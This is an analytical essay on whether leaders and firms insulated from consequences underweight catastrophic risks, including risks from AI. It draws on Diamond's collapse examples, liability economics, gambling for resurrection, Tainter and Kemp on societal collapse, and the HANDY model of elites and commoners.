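# Do decision-makers shielded from consequences underweight catastrophic technology risk?

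## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a 2003 lecture published on the website Edge, the geographer Jared Diamond argued that societies are more likely to ruin themselves when the people in charge can "insulate themselves from the consequences of their actions", because those people sometimes gain from things that hurt everybody else. One of Diamond's examples was the American energy company Enron, whose executives, Diamond said, looted it after working out correctly that they would probably get away with it.

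In a Fortune commentary, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives who knowingly put the public at risk should personally face legal consequences, in addition to any penalty for their companies. Such a demand depends on the claim that shielded decision-makers underweight catastrophic technology risk. A shielded decision-maker is someone who chooses a risk but would bear little of the loss, or would bear it much later than others. Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes mass death, the lasting ruin of a society, or human extinction. To underweight a possible loss is to give it less weight than it would get if everyone's losses counted equally.

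Diamond's counter-example was the Netherlands. On a drive through the countryside, Diamond asked Dutch colleagues why such a high proportion of Dutch people belong to environmental organisations. They answered by pointing to the land around them, which was a polder, an area 22 feet below sea level that the Dutch had ringed with dikes and pumped dry. Rich people do not live on top of the dikes with the poor below, they said, so everybody drowns if the dikes burst. On 1 February 1953 a storm broke through and nearly 2,000 people died, and the country spent billions on stronger barriers. On this account, Dutch decision-makers compromise because they know they cannot insulate themselves from their mistakes. This explanation comes from an anecdote, and Dutch history would have to support it.

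Diamond has made the claim in a modest form and a bold one. The 2003 lecture divided bad group decisions into four steps: a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Insulated elites were one item on a long list of causes, and came under the third step alongside religious values, short-term thinking and psychological denial. The bold form appeared two years later in a New York Times essay. *The Ends of the World as We Know Them* (Diamond, 2005) called an insulated elite "a built-in blueprint for failure". The modest form could be true even if the bold one is false, since a society may survive considerable selfishness among its leaders.

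### Three terms from economics

Economists have their own vocabulary for what Diamond described. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will pay if it goes wrong. The American judge Frank Easterbrook, whom an article from the Cato Institute quotes, put it plainly: "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". The everyday case is the driver who grows a little careless because the insurer will pay for the dent. (The same article argues that insurance often works the other way, because insurers give their customers both a reason to be careful and the know-how.)

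An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, as when a driver injures a pedestrian. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, notes that American car insurers paid out $196 billion in claims in 2011, while accidents cost more than $1 trillion in total. Victims bear part of the difference, and insurers almost never compensate them fully. But an externality can exist without changing anyone's behaviour. The fact that the pedestrian bears a cost the driver did not pay does not prove that the driver would have gone slower if he had been made to pay it.

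Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Suppose someone puts $10,000 into a company that runs a restaurant, and a kitchen fire destroys $2 million of the neighbours' property. If the company has no insurance and little money, the investor loses the $10,000 and the neighbours bear most of the damage. If the restaurant had prospered, the investor would have kept a full share of the profit.

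Diamond's account of mining in Montana includes all of this. Until 1971 the state had no law requiring companies to clean up the mines they abandoned, and companies dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds. After Montana passed such a law, mining companies found that they could take out the ore and declare bankruptcy before they had to pay for the cleanup, which has since cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

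### Less, later, or after leaving office

"Insulated" covers at least three different situations in Diamond's writing, and it helps to pull them apart.

Some decision-makers lose less than other people. Diamond's usual example is the gated community in Los Angeles, which he uses again in *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, an article for Times Higher Education (Diamond, 2005). Its residents have private guards, schools and pensions, and drink bottled water, so they lose little when the public versions decline. The Montana mine owners are another example, since bankruptcy capped what they could lose.

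Other decision-makers lose as much as anyone, but later. Diamond's Maya kings lived on food and taxes from commoners and stayed well fed while the commoners went hungry, but this only put the kings "among the last to starve". (Archaeologists dispute much of this history.) Such a king has every long-run reason to save the forests, but no signal reaches him while he can still save them. Diamond argued in the New York Times essay that the elites began to feel deprived only once the damage was beyond repair.

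Some decision-makers are shielded because they have left by the time the loss arrives. In his 2003 lecture, Diamond describes international logging companies that lease land in one country, cut down the forest and move on to the next. The people who inherit the bare hills "cannot vote or complain". A minister who approves a badly sited reactor and retires ten years before it fails has the same protection. Diamond's example of the opposite is the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from the seventeenth century, who expected to hand their power to their children and who replanted the country's forests.

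A person can have more than one of these protections, and a measure that removes one may leave another in place. Making executives hold shares in their company exposes them to a loss that comes next year, but not to one that comes after they have sold. A rule that lets a company reclaim past bonuses also applies to people who have left. Such a rule would not have helped the Maya, because their kings were going to suffer the full consequences anyway.

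### Four explanations that look the same from outside

When a company or a government runs a risk that seems far too large to everyone else, underweighting is one of four possible explanations. It means that the people in charge know about the danger but would take it more seriously if they faced it themselves.

Decision-makers may neglect a risk because they don't know about it or because they don't care, and Diamond's account moves between the two explanations. In the Times Higher Education article, the Maya kings "did not notice" that commoners were becoming malnourished, while the residents of gated Los Angeles "lack the personal motivation" to solve public problems. Living apart can produce either ignorance or indifference. The 2003 lecture has a clearer example of ignorance. Montana's largest private landowner is a timber company with its head office in Seattle, and its executives may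 not realise that weeds are overrunning their land. The weeds cost the company money, so the executives are hardly shielded from the consequences, but they are far from the land.

Decision-makers may know the risk, count everyone's losses fairly, and still judge the gain worth it. Or they may dislike the risk but take it because a rival will if they don't. The writer Jasmine Sun described both attitudes in a 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Sun said many people in the AI industry are willing to accept the risk for the sake of the future they hope to reach. Sun was more disturbed by the belief that somebody is bound to build the technology anyway: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Diamond described the same problem, which economists call the tragedy of the commons, among fishermen who each reason that others will catch any fish they leave. The Maya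 kings may have faced it too, since Diamond says they had to concentrate on fighting one another.

The explanations matter because each calls for a different remedy. Someone who underweights a loss might act differently if they had to share it, while someone who does not know about the risk needs an inspector or a warning. Neither remedy will do much to sway a person who has weighed everything and decided to go ahead. In that case, the useful questions are whether the person's estimates are right and who gave them the authority to take risks on other people's behalf. Companies in a race need a rule that binds all of them, because penalizing only one would shift its business to the others. In practice the motives overlap, and people who profit from a risk have an incentive to believe that it is worth taking or that a rival would take it anyway.

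Diamond also told a story that is hard to reconcile with his polder example. In a valley below a high dam, people who live closer to the dam say they are more worried that it will burst, until the last few miles, where concern falls to zero even though the people there would certainly drown. Diamond attributed this to psychological denial but named no survey, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the story. Families under the dam and in the polder both live below a wall holding back water, yet in Diamond's accounts the first ignore the danger and the second organise against it. If both stories are true, sharing the danger is not enough to make people take it seriously.

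### Comparing like with like

The direct way to test the claim is to compare shielded and unshielded people who face the same risk and see whether the shielded ones take more of it. This is difficult because people often choose how shielded they are. For example, drivers who know they are reckless have more reason to buy generous insurance, so well-insured drivers would crash more often even if insurance changed nobody's driving.

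Weisburd (2012), in *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts*, addressed this problem using data from a large Israeli company. All the employees in the sample drove their own cars. Those on collective-bargaining contracts got free insurance from the employer, and those on individual contracts bought their own, so free cover depended on the job rather than the driver's taste for risk. An accident cost the first group about $120, and the second about $160 plus a penalty of $80 to $400 at the next renewal. In the version published in 2015, free cover saved a driver $235 per accident on average, and each $100 of saving raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the 16.3 per cent average. The 2012 draft put the effect at about twice that size, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure. Different jobs may also attract different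 drivers, and Weisburd tried to account for this by checking how new employees' accident rates changed after their first period of cover.

Insurers' records also contain only the accidents people report, and a driver who pays less to report a scrape has more reason to report it. Jin raises this objection to all studies that rely on claims, including Weisburd's, and instead measured risky behaviour directly. Working with a ride-hailing company, Jin used the sensors in drivers' phones to detect when they were holding the phone at the wheel, over more than ten million trips. Holding the phone did make accidents more likely. When changes in state rules cut the drivers' insurance cover, Jin detected no change in how much they held their phones. Jin then sent a single text message to a random group of the heaviest users, pointing out the habit and mentioning that passenger complaints could lead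 to suspension. Phone use fell by a third on the first day and settled at 15 per cent below its old level after a month. It fell even when there was no passenger in the car.

So these drivers were more inattentive than shielded, and a warning changed their behavior when a financial loss had not. But the result has a relevant limit, because the rule changes reduced only the drivers' cover for their own medical bills and for losses that an at-fault party failed to pay. They still had almost unlimited cover for harm to third parties, so the changes never made them pay for a stranger's injuries.

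For catastrophes, it is even more important to measure the risks people take, not only the accidents that result. Through luck, a reckless operator can go decades without an accident while a careful one has one. With the worst technological risks, there may be no disaster to study until it is too late to learn from it. Investigators can still examine the safety margins people chose beforehand, the tests they skipped and the warnings they overruled.

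### Why famous collapses cannot settle it

Diamond's own evidence came mostly from collapses, meaning rapid and lasting losses of political organisation, often with a fall in population. Studying only cases where the outcome occurred can mislead, as Geddes (1990) shows in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars trying to explain fast economic growth had focused on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments controlled labour tightly while their economies boomed, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included many countries that had repressed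 labour and stayed poor, it accounted for 7 per cent, and growth was slightly slower where repression was higher. Geddes cautioned that such a simple test could not disprove the theory.

The same problem arises with insulated kings as with repressed workers. Perhaps every society on the list of famous collapses had rulers who lived in palaces off other people's taxes, but so did the Ottoman Empire, which Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, count among the states that survived decades of famine and plague. In their database of more than 150 past crises, similar shocks led to very different outcomes. The Mughal Empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and Ashikaga Japan all got through serious droughts. Several cities in Mesoamerica thrived in the same dry conditions that helped to bring down the Maya. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding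 of societal responses to climate change*, identify five pathways by which populations survived a changing climate and often did well.

Diamond does include societies that survived, among them Japan, Iceland, Tikopia and the Netherlands. But Diamond knew each society's fate before judging how insulated its rulers had been, and it is easy to find a detached elite in a society one already knows to have failed. Whether a society collapsed at all can also be disputed. According to *The human experience of social transformation*, a comparative study from 2018, archaeologists now often avoid the word "collapse" because in some places the population carried on after the supposed end and "reorganisation" describes events better. A sounder historical test would rate how insulated the rulers were, in both surviving and failed societies, before looking at what happened to each society.

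None of this counts against the idea itself. Hoyer and colleagues think that groups with entrenched power and wealth can block adaptation by defending the status quo as conditions get worse, a view close to Diamond's. In 2023, they were still working on measuring how strongly such internal pressures affect a society's fate.

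## How does being shielded change the risk a person chooses?

Suppose an explosion at a chemical company's plant would do $10 billion of damage. A new safety system would cost $30 million and cut the chance of an explosion by half a percentage point. This would reduce the expected damage by $50 million, so a company that counted everyone's losses would buy the system.

Now let L be the loss, d the cut in its probability, c the cost of the precaution, and s the share of the loss that falls on the decision-maker. Someone who looks only at their own expected losses takes the precaution if

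s × d × L ≥ c

A company with assets of $2,000 million can pay for at most a fifth of the damage. The system therefore saves the company only a fifth of $50 million, or $10 million, which is less than the $30 million it costs. The company would buy the system only if it bore at least 60 per cent of the loss, since $30 million is 60 per cent of $50 million.

The rule makes shielded people reckless about only some precautions. This company would still rightly buy a $5 million safety system and refuse a $60 million one. It chooses wrongly only when a precaution costs between $10 million and $50 million. If it bore the whole loss, it would be following the test known in American courts as the Learned Hand formula. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on AI and liability, explains that under this test a party is liable if the burden of precautions is less than the likelihood of the harm times its size.

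The rule also assumes that the decision-maker pays the full cost of the precaution. A shareholder who would bear 1 per cent of the loss and 1 per cent of the cost still has good reason to choose well. People have an incentive to take too little precaution when their share of the loss is smaller than their share of the cost.

### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A person or company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 bill exactly like one with a $30,000 bill, because either would take everything. Such a person may take up an activity that does more harm than good, and may then be careless about it. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses,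 and then spend too little on making it safe.

The problem gets worse as the possible catastrophe gets bigger, because the company can't lose more than its assets. If the chemical plant could do $100 billion of damage, the safety system would be worth $500 million to society but still only $10 million to the company.

The same company can therefore be able to pay for a large accident and be judgment-proof for a catastrophe. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, judged in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion could pay about 3 per cent of that.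 Small companies reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner if their product spreads at low cost. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that offer automated legal help to thousands of people and could not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

The risk a company chooses also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose the safety system cuts the chance of an explosion from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Under strict liability, it saves the $2,000 million company $10 million, as before. Under negligence, buying it frees the company from liability altogether, which is worth 2 per cent of $2,000 million, or $40 million. That is more than the system costs, so the company buys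 it. Shavell proved that the negligence rule generally reduces the problem in this way, but it helps less with rare disasters. If the system cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, escaping liability would be worth only $20 million, less than the system costs, and the company wouldn't buy it. A court also has to know what proper care is, and *Unsettled Law* finds this unclear for general-purpose AI.

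Judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay for all the harm they might cause, have little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly, but if they can't, fully insured people take no care.

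Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that cannot pay damages from companies that escape detection. A polluter who escapes detection half the time bears half the expected loss. A court can correct for this by doubling the damages, but doubling them has no effect on a company that could not have paid the original sum.

Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability, but thinks the basic model is too simple, partly because it ignores future profits. The owners of a bankrupt company lose these as well as its present assets. If future profits were worth $4,000 million to the chemical company's owners, they would have $6,000 million at stake, just enough to make the safety system worth buying. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. But in their model,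 a company that is more likely to fail through poor profits than through an accident has a reason to save money on safety, and may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

### When having something to lose makes things worse

In a simple example, a leader at war will lose office unless the result is worth at least 10 on some scale of national benefit. A negotiated peace is worth 5. A new offensive has a 30 per cent chance of a result worth 20 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth minus 50. Its expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 50, which is minus 29, so peace is far better for the country. But a leader who cares only about staying in office will choose the offensive, because it offers a 30 per cent chance of doing so and peace offers none.

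Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The leader has a lot at stake personally, but loses the same thing whether the result is 5 or minus 50. Suppose instead that a disaster means prison for the leader, while a disappointing peace means only retirement. If staying in office counts as 1, retirement as 0 and prison as minus 1, the offensive is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or minus 0.4, and the leader chooses peace. If the disappointing peace also led to prison, the leader would choose the offensive. A harsh penalty for failure reduces risk only if it is harsher for a ruinous failure than for a modest one.

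Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argued that citizens often cannot tell whether starting a war was a sensible decision, so they have to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of dismissal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives them a reason to continue a losing war that a well-informed public would end. Some leaders also lose their jobs even though they made the best decision available.

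Better information may not stop leaders from gambling. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which leaders gamble even though everyone has full information, because their supporters cannot commit to keeping a leader who does badly. They avoid risk while their position is safe and seek it when they are heading for dismissal. Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany, whose leaders were desperate for an acceptable peace by the end of 1916. They launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. One well-chosen case shows that the mechanism can operate but does not establish how often it does.

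### Losses that come late

Even someone who would bear the whole loss may neglect it if it is far enough away. If the chemical company discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a $50 million expected loss counts as $31 million today if it is five years away, and $28 million if it is six years away. The company would therefore buy the $30 million safety system to guard against the earlier loss but not the later one.

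Some discounting is reasonable for everyone, since money can earn interest. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the system would be worth buying against a danger up to 17 years away. If that is the right rate for society, the company is wrong not to buy the system for dangers between six and 17 years away.

A decision-maker who expects to leave before an accident happens may not count the loss at all. Suppose a safety system costs $30 million and its $50 million benefit is spread evenly over 40 years. If the plant's manager expects to stay for four years, only $5 million of the benefit falls within that time, while the full cost comes out of this year's budget. In a 2024 book on catastrophic technologies, quoted by Trout, John Downer argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold managers to account for preventing very rare accidents.

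### People who see less danger

All these calculations assume that decision-makers know the odds. A manager whose company would bear the whole loss might believe that the safety system would cut the chance of an explosion by 0.1 percentage points, when the true figure is 0.5. The manager would then expect the system to save $10 million, the same amount the judgment-proof company expected, and would also refuse to buy it.

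Optimists may end up in charge of dangerous projects because people who expect a disaster look for work elsewhere. Promotion can also favour optimists. For example, ten managers might compete for the top job. Five choose a safe project worth 5, and the other five choose a gamble with the same odds as the offensive because they overestimate it. If the gambles are independent, the chance that at least one pays off is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A board that promotes the best performer will usually pick a gambler, even though the gamble loses 29 on average.

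Using a formal model, Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, similarly found that overconfident managers are more likely than rational ones to become chief executive, even when the board is trying to maximise the company's value. Once in the job, these managers also spend too little on gathering information, which is a bad trait in someone responsible for a hazard.

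More confident executives are moderately more likely to be promoted to CEO. In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues inferred executives' confidence from their share options. Their sample covered 10,595 top executives of American firms between 1994 and 2016, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist*. Companies that promoted from within had about four plausible candidates on average, so a typical candidate had a 25 per cent chance of becoming CEO. For a candidate one standard deviation more confident, the chance was about 30 per cent. The effect was strongest where directors were busy or entrenched, perhaps because such boards mistake luck for skill.

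Boards sometimes correct for this. *Who shall succeed?*, another study of how boards choose chief executives, found that boards that had fired one tended to pick a rational successor, whatever the previous one had been like. Also, an executive who is confident about a company's prospects may still recognize physical danger.

Competition between organisations can also select for optimism. Trout suggests that the AI developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. Even if ten laboratories all mean well, suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when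 decision-makers are not shielded from the consequences.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | When people should take the most risk | What should make them more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | The possible damage far exceeds what they own | More of their own money at stake, or insurance priced according to their care |
| Gambling for resurrection | They are failing, and every safe option costs them their position | A tolerable way out, or penalties that rise with the damage |
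| Delay and short tenure | The damage would come late, or after they leave | Longer terms, or pay they can lose years afterwards |
| Selection of optimists | The post attracts confident people, or goes to whoever had the best recent results | Different people, or someone with the power to overrule them |

A company close to bankruptcy may neglect safety because it has little left to lose or because only a lucky break can save it. These motives are hard to tell apart, but the company's safety record from when it was doing well can help. A company with few assets and large hazards would probably have been careless even then, whereas one gambling on a lucky break would probably have become careless only when its finances began to worsen.

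Optimists are easier to recognise because they expose themselves to the danger. A founder who thinks the plant is safe may keep a whole fortune in the company and live next door. An owner who knows the danger and counts on bankruptcy for protection has good reason to take money out and live somewhere else. Raising the personal stakes should change the owner's behaviour much more than the founder's, and so would a risk that could kill them both.

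These mechanisms are not needed to explain why societies in general do too little about catastrophes. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, attributes the neglect of rare disasters to habits of mind and political pressures. Voters who are fully exposed to the danger can share those habits. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, governments underweight these risks, but the voters who would suffer from them may too.

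## What do theories of societal collapse say about insulated elites?

Theorists of societal collapse disagree about how much rulers matter. Rulers can also underweight a danger without destroying their society. The anthropologist Tainter (1988), in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, traced collapse to the growing resources needed to run a society, and thought that blaming its leaders explained very little. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, considers domination by elites central to collapse. In a mathematical model called HANDY, elites consume so much that their society starves, but the model does not include decision-making.

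### Complexity that stops paying

On Tainter's theory, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, train specialists, dig canals and raise armies, all of which require food and labour. People first try the solutions that are easiest and use the fewest resources, so each later round of investment tends to bring a smaller benefit.

Suppose a kingdom spends 10 units of grain on its first canals and officials, which raises its harvest by 50 units. A second 10 units bring in 15 more, and a third 10 bring in only 8. The kingdom still seems to be doing well, with 73 units gained for 30 spent, but it lost 2 on the last round. The gain from the latest round of spending is the marginal return, and Tainter argued that it often declines as societies grow more complex.

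Declining returns make a society vulnerable in two ways. It spends its reserves on everyday costs, so it has little left when a serious drought or invasion comes. Its members also have less reason to stay together. Villagers and nobles pay higher taxes while the roads, canals and frontier defences get worse. Some of them would be better off alone, which makes collapse "an economical alternative" to yet more spending.

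Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Plunder made the early conquests very profitable, but after the conquests stopped, the empire still had to pay for garrisons and administrators for centuries. Rome survived military disasters in the war against Hannibal in the late third century BC, but the battle of Hadrianople in AD 378 did it grave harm, even though the losses were smaller relative to the empire's size and wealth. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the western empire dealt with similar threats more cheaply.

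Tainter added that a society can collapse only if no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. When the Byzantine Empire weakened, its rivals expanded into the territory it lost, so there was no sudden loss of political organisation. A state among rivals of similar strength cannot simplify alone, because the others would absorb it. Each has to keep spending, whatever the return, until all of them are exhausted at about the same time. A ruler in that position could be unable to stop even if they saw the danger clearly and cared about it.

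The theory also reverses Diamond's account of who suffers. Farmers can still grow food after a government disappears, and they no longer have to support it. Collapse is most clearly a disaster for people who can't produce their own food, such as administrators. If so, collapse happens even though rulers are among the people most exposed to it. This account is harder to accept where the population also crashed, although Tainter replied that the timing of such losses is often unclear and that some of the missing people may have moved away.

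### Are bad rulers too common to explain collapse?

Tainter's 1988 book also reviews dozens of theories, going back to Plato, that blame collapse on selfish or incompetent rulers. Its main objection is that such rulers are common, while collapse is rare. Some exploitation is normal in any society with social classes, as is some bad government in any society with a government. Many historians think the Roman elite was already corrupt in the first century BC, about five hundred years before the western empire fell, so corruption doesn't readily explain why the empire fell when it did.

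Another objection is that rulers live off the people they tax, so self-interest should make them look after those people, as a farmer looks after oxen. Explaining a collapse by saying that a particular elite failed to do so only restates the puzzle. The book sets this kind of explanation aside until someone finds conditions under which elites act wisely or unwisely.

It is equally sceptical of the idea that societies collapse because they fail to respond to a problem. Large administrations are good at dealing with shortages. The loss of forests, which one historian blamed for the fall of Rome, spurred economic development in England and helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Complex societies can also change course. Rome reorganised itself after the crises of the third century, and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma II and the Inca ruler Huascar both seem to have been reforming costly systems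 of conquest when the Spanish arrived.

These are good objections to greed as an explanation, because greed is more or less constant. They are weaker objections to insulation, which can vary from one ruler to another. The argument from self-interest assumes that harm to the peasants will reach the ruler in time to matter to him. A king who needs an army this year and expects to reign for ten more may have good reason to exhaust land that will fail in thirty. Insulation may therefore be the missing condition that separates wise elites from unwise ones. To show that it is, historians would have to find that rulers were more insulated before a collapse than in the centuries when the same society was coping.

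### The reply, and two Mesopotamian cases

In his 2003 lecture, Diamond said that Tainter had ruled out environmental mismanagement as a cause of collapse because he assumed societies would never make such bad mistakes, "yet it's now clear that they did". In *Collapse* (2005), the book that grew out of this work, Diamond adds that the idea surprised Tainter so much that he dismissed it out of hand.

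The lecture is not quite fair to Tainter. It joins sentences from two separate passages of his book, reverses their order, and leaves out what comes next. Tainter went on to ask which structural, political, ideological or economic factors had prevented a sensible response, and Diamond set out to answer that question.

Diamond's more useful reply is about motive. He thought that perhaps the most common failure was not even trying to solve a known problem, often because the people who gain from a bad situation are few and highly motivated. Tainter's farmer looks after his oxen because he owns them and will need them next year, but Diamond's logging companies lease a forest and move on, so they have no such reason to look after it.

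In *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse* (2005), a set of comments, Tainter complained that Diamond could not show that the environment was decisive, and so fell back on whether leaders had courage and luck. Tainter also pointed out that environmental damage often appears long after the decision that caused it, so people may not see the connection. Although Diamond blames insulated elites, the geographer David Demeritt objected that he tends to treat societies as undifferentiated wholes, which obscures who wins and who loses.

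Tainter (2006) came closer to Diamond's position in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*. He found no confirmed case in which overpopulation or mass consumption had ruined the land and brought down a society, but he attributed the failure of the land in two Mesopotamian cases to mismanagement by the elite.

The older case is the Third Dynasty of Ur, which expanded irrigation in southern Mesopotamia around 2100 BC. Too much irrigation brings salty groundwater up into the soil. Crop yields had averaged 2,030 litres a hectare some centuries earlier, and under this dynasty they fell to 1,134. (At least one scholar doubts that salt was to blame.)

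The better-documented case is the Abbasid Caliphate, which ruled from 750. Its tax stayed the same whatever the harvest, so peasants had to farm intensively to pay it. Officials sometimes demanded payment before the harvest, and even before the next year's harvest. Meanwhile, the caliphs built a new capital at Samarra that stretched 35 kilometres along the Tigris. Salt returned to the fields, peasants revolted, and civil war left nobody to manage the canals. State revenue fell by 55 per cent between 788 and 915.

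According to Tainter, the government either did not hear that the farms were failing or did not care. Diamond's account of the Maya kings leaves open the same two possibilities, ignorance and indifference. A fixed tax could have produced both. As long as peasants could somehow pay it, a bad harvest cost the treasury nothing, so the caliph had less reason to care and one fewer way of finding out. But the caliphs also had to pay for frequent wars with the Byzantine Empire, and may have felt that they had no choice. Tainter concluded that the reasons these elites acted against their own long-term interests "remain to be determined".

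### Ruthless leaders and land that people cannot leave

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) offers a theory of where such rulers come from. A "Goliath" is a society built on dominance hierarchies, in which some people control others largely by the threat of force. According to Kemp, Goliaths need three things to grow: a resource that is easy to loot, such as grain, which ripens at a predictable time and keeps for months; weapons that a small group can keep to itself; and land that people cannot easily leave to escape their rulers, such as a narrow river valley with desert on both sides.

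The hierarchy then undermines itself because growing inequality weakens the society, so that a drought or an invasion it might once have survived can break it. Contests for status also tend to bring ruthless people to the top.

Ruthlessness and shielding from consequences are different problems. Making leaders share a risk might lead shielded rulers to take it seriously, but it does little about ruthless ones, who might still sacrifice everyone else to stay in power. Addressing ruthlessness requires changing who gets power or how much of it any one person holds. Kemp's proposals include citizens' juries.

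Kemp and Tainter agree that ordinary people can end up better off after a collapse, but they disagree about what hierarchies are for. Scholars have long disagreed about whether states arose to solve common problems or to protect the rich. Tainter thought both views had merit and that complexity would bring declining returns under either. Kemp explains hierarchies mainly by domination, and he gives more weight to who extracts the benefits than to the burdens of complexity.

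Tainter's objection about bad rulers applies here too. If every Goliath was unequal, inequality alone cannot explain why one fell in its second century and another in its eighth. Kemp's argument requires that inequality rose before the falls or was worse in the societies that fell sooner. Good evidence on this was scarce when Kemp began. In an earlier article in *Cliodynamics*, Levitt wrote that the role of inequality in the collapse of ancient states had received "no robust analysis". That criticism is a little harsh on Tainter's book, which Levitt included in it, because the book discusses class conflict at length, though it never measures inequality. Kemp has since co-written a survival analysis of past states.

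### A model in which elites starve last

*Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction* (Motesharrei, 2014) presents the HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) model, which Safa Motesharrei developed with Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay from a classic model of wolves and rabbits. People replace the wolves and natural resources the rabbits. Unlike wolves, people can store what they take, and in the model a small elite draws more from the store than everyone else. The model has four equations, one for each quantity that changes.

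| Quantity | Change per year | What the terms do |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners, C | b₁C − m₁C | Births minus deaths |
| Elites, E | b₂E − m₂E | Births minus deaths |
| Nature, N | gN(K − N) − qCN | Regrowth, minus what commoners extract |
| Stored wealth, W | qCN − P₁ − P₂ | What commoners extract, minus what commoners (P₁) and elites (P₂) consume |

The letters b and m stand for birth and death rates. Nature regrows at a speed set by g, up to a maximum size K, and regrows fastest at half that size. Each worker extracts a fraction q of nature every year. Only commoners work, so E does not appear in the extraction term.

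A commoner's full pay is just enough to live on, and an elite person's is some multiple of that, such as 100 times. Everyone receives full pay as long as the store holds enough for at least ten years of it. Below that threshold, the model cuts everybody's pay in proportion. The death rate is 1 per cent a year for people with enough to live on and rises to 7 per cent for people with nothing.

If the store falls to half the threshold, commoners get half of what they need and their death rate rises to 4 per cent. With a birth rate of 3 per cent, their numbers shrink by 1 per cent a year. The elites' share also halves, but they still get 50 times what they need, so their numbers keep growing by 2 per cent a year. Elites begin to go hungry only when the store drops below a hundredth of the threshold. Diamond's Maya kings, who were among the last to starve, had the same kind of protection.

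Stored food causes another delay, which protects everybody. People can live off earlier harvests for years after nature has begun to fail.

In one published run, the society starts with 100 commoners, 0.001 elites (the equations allow fractions of a person), untouched nature and an empty store. Both classes have a birth rate of 3 per cent, and elites get 100 times a commoner's pay. Each worker extracts 0.00000667 of nature a year, the rate at which a society without elites could support its largest lasting population, 75,000 people.

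For about 500 years, the simulation looks almost the same as one with no elites, which stabilises without collapsing. By then there are about 20 elites, whose pay would support 2,000 commoners. The elite population grows at 2 per cent a year and reaches nearly 1,000 by year 700, when its full pay would support almost 100,000 commoners, more than the land could ever feed. The commoners die out first, then the elites die out because nobody is left to work, and nature recovers.

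Motesharrei suggests that wealth allows elites to continue "business as usual" as catastrophe approaches, and that this may help to explain why the rulers of Rome and the Maya seemed oblivious. But elites in the HANDY model cannot change course, because the extraction rate and the pay ratio stay fixed throughout each run. The equations also do not represent what elites know, so perfectly informed and completely oblivious elites would produce the same curves. The model shows that unequal pay can delay hunger among the rich, but it provides no evidence for or against the interpretation that they then neglect the danger.

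The collapse follows from how the model treats population. If both classes have the same birth rate and elites get any more pay than commoners, the two can never reach a steady state together. When hunger has raised the commoners' death rate to match their birth rate, the elites are still eating better, so their numbers are still growing. Motesharrei finds a stable unequal society by cutting the pay ratio to 10 and setting the birth rate at 6.5 per cent for commoners and 2 per cent for elites. But under the model's rules, the commoners in this society live on a twelfth of what they need, and 6.5 per cent of them die every year.

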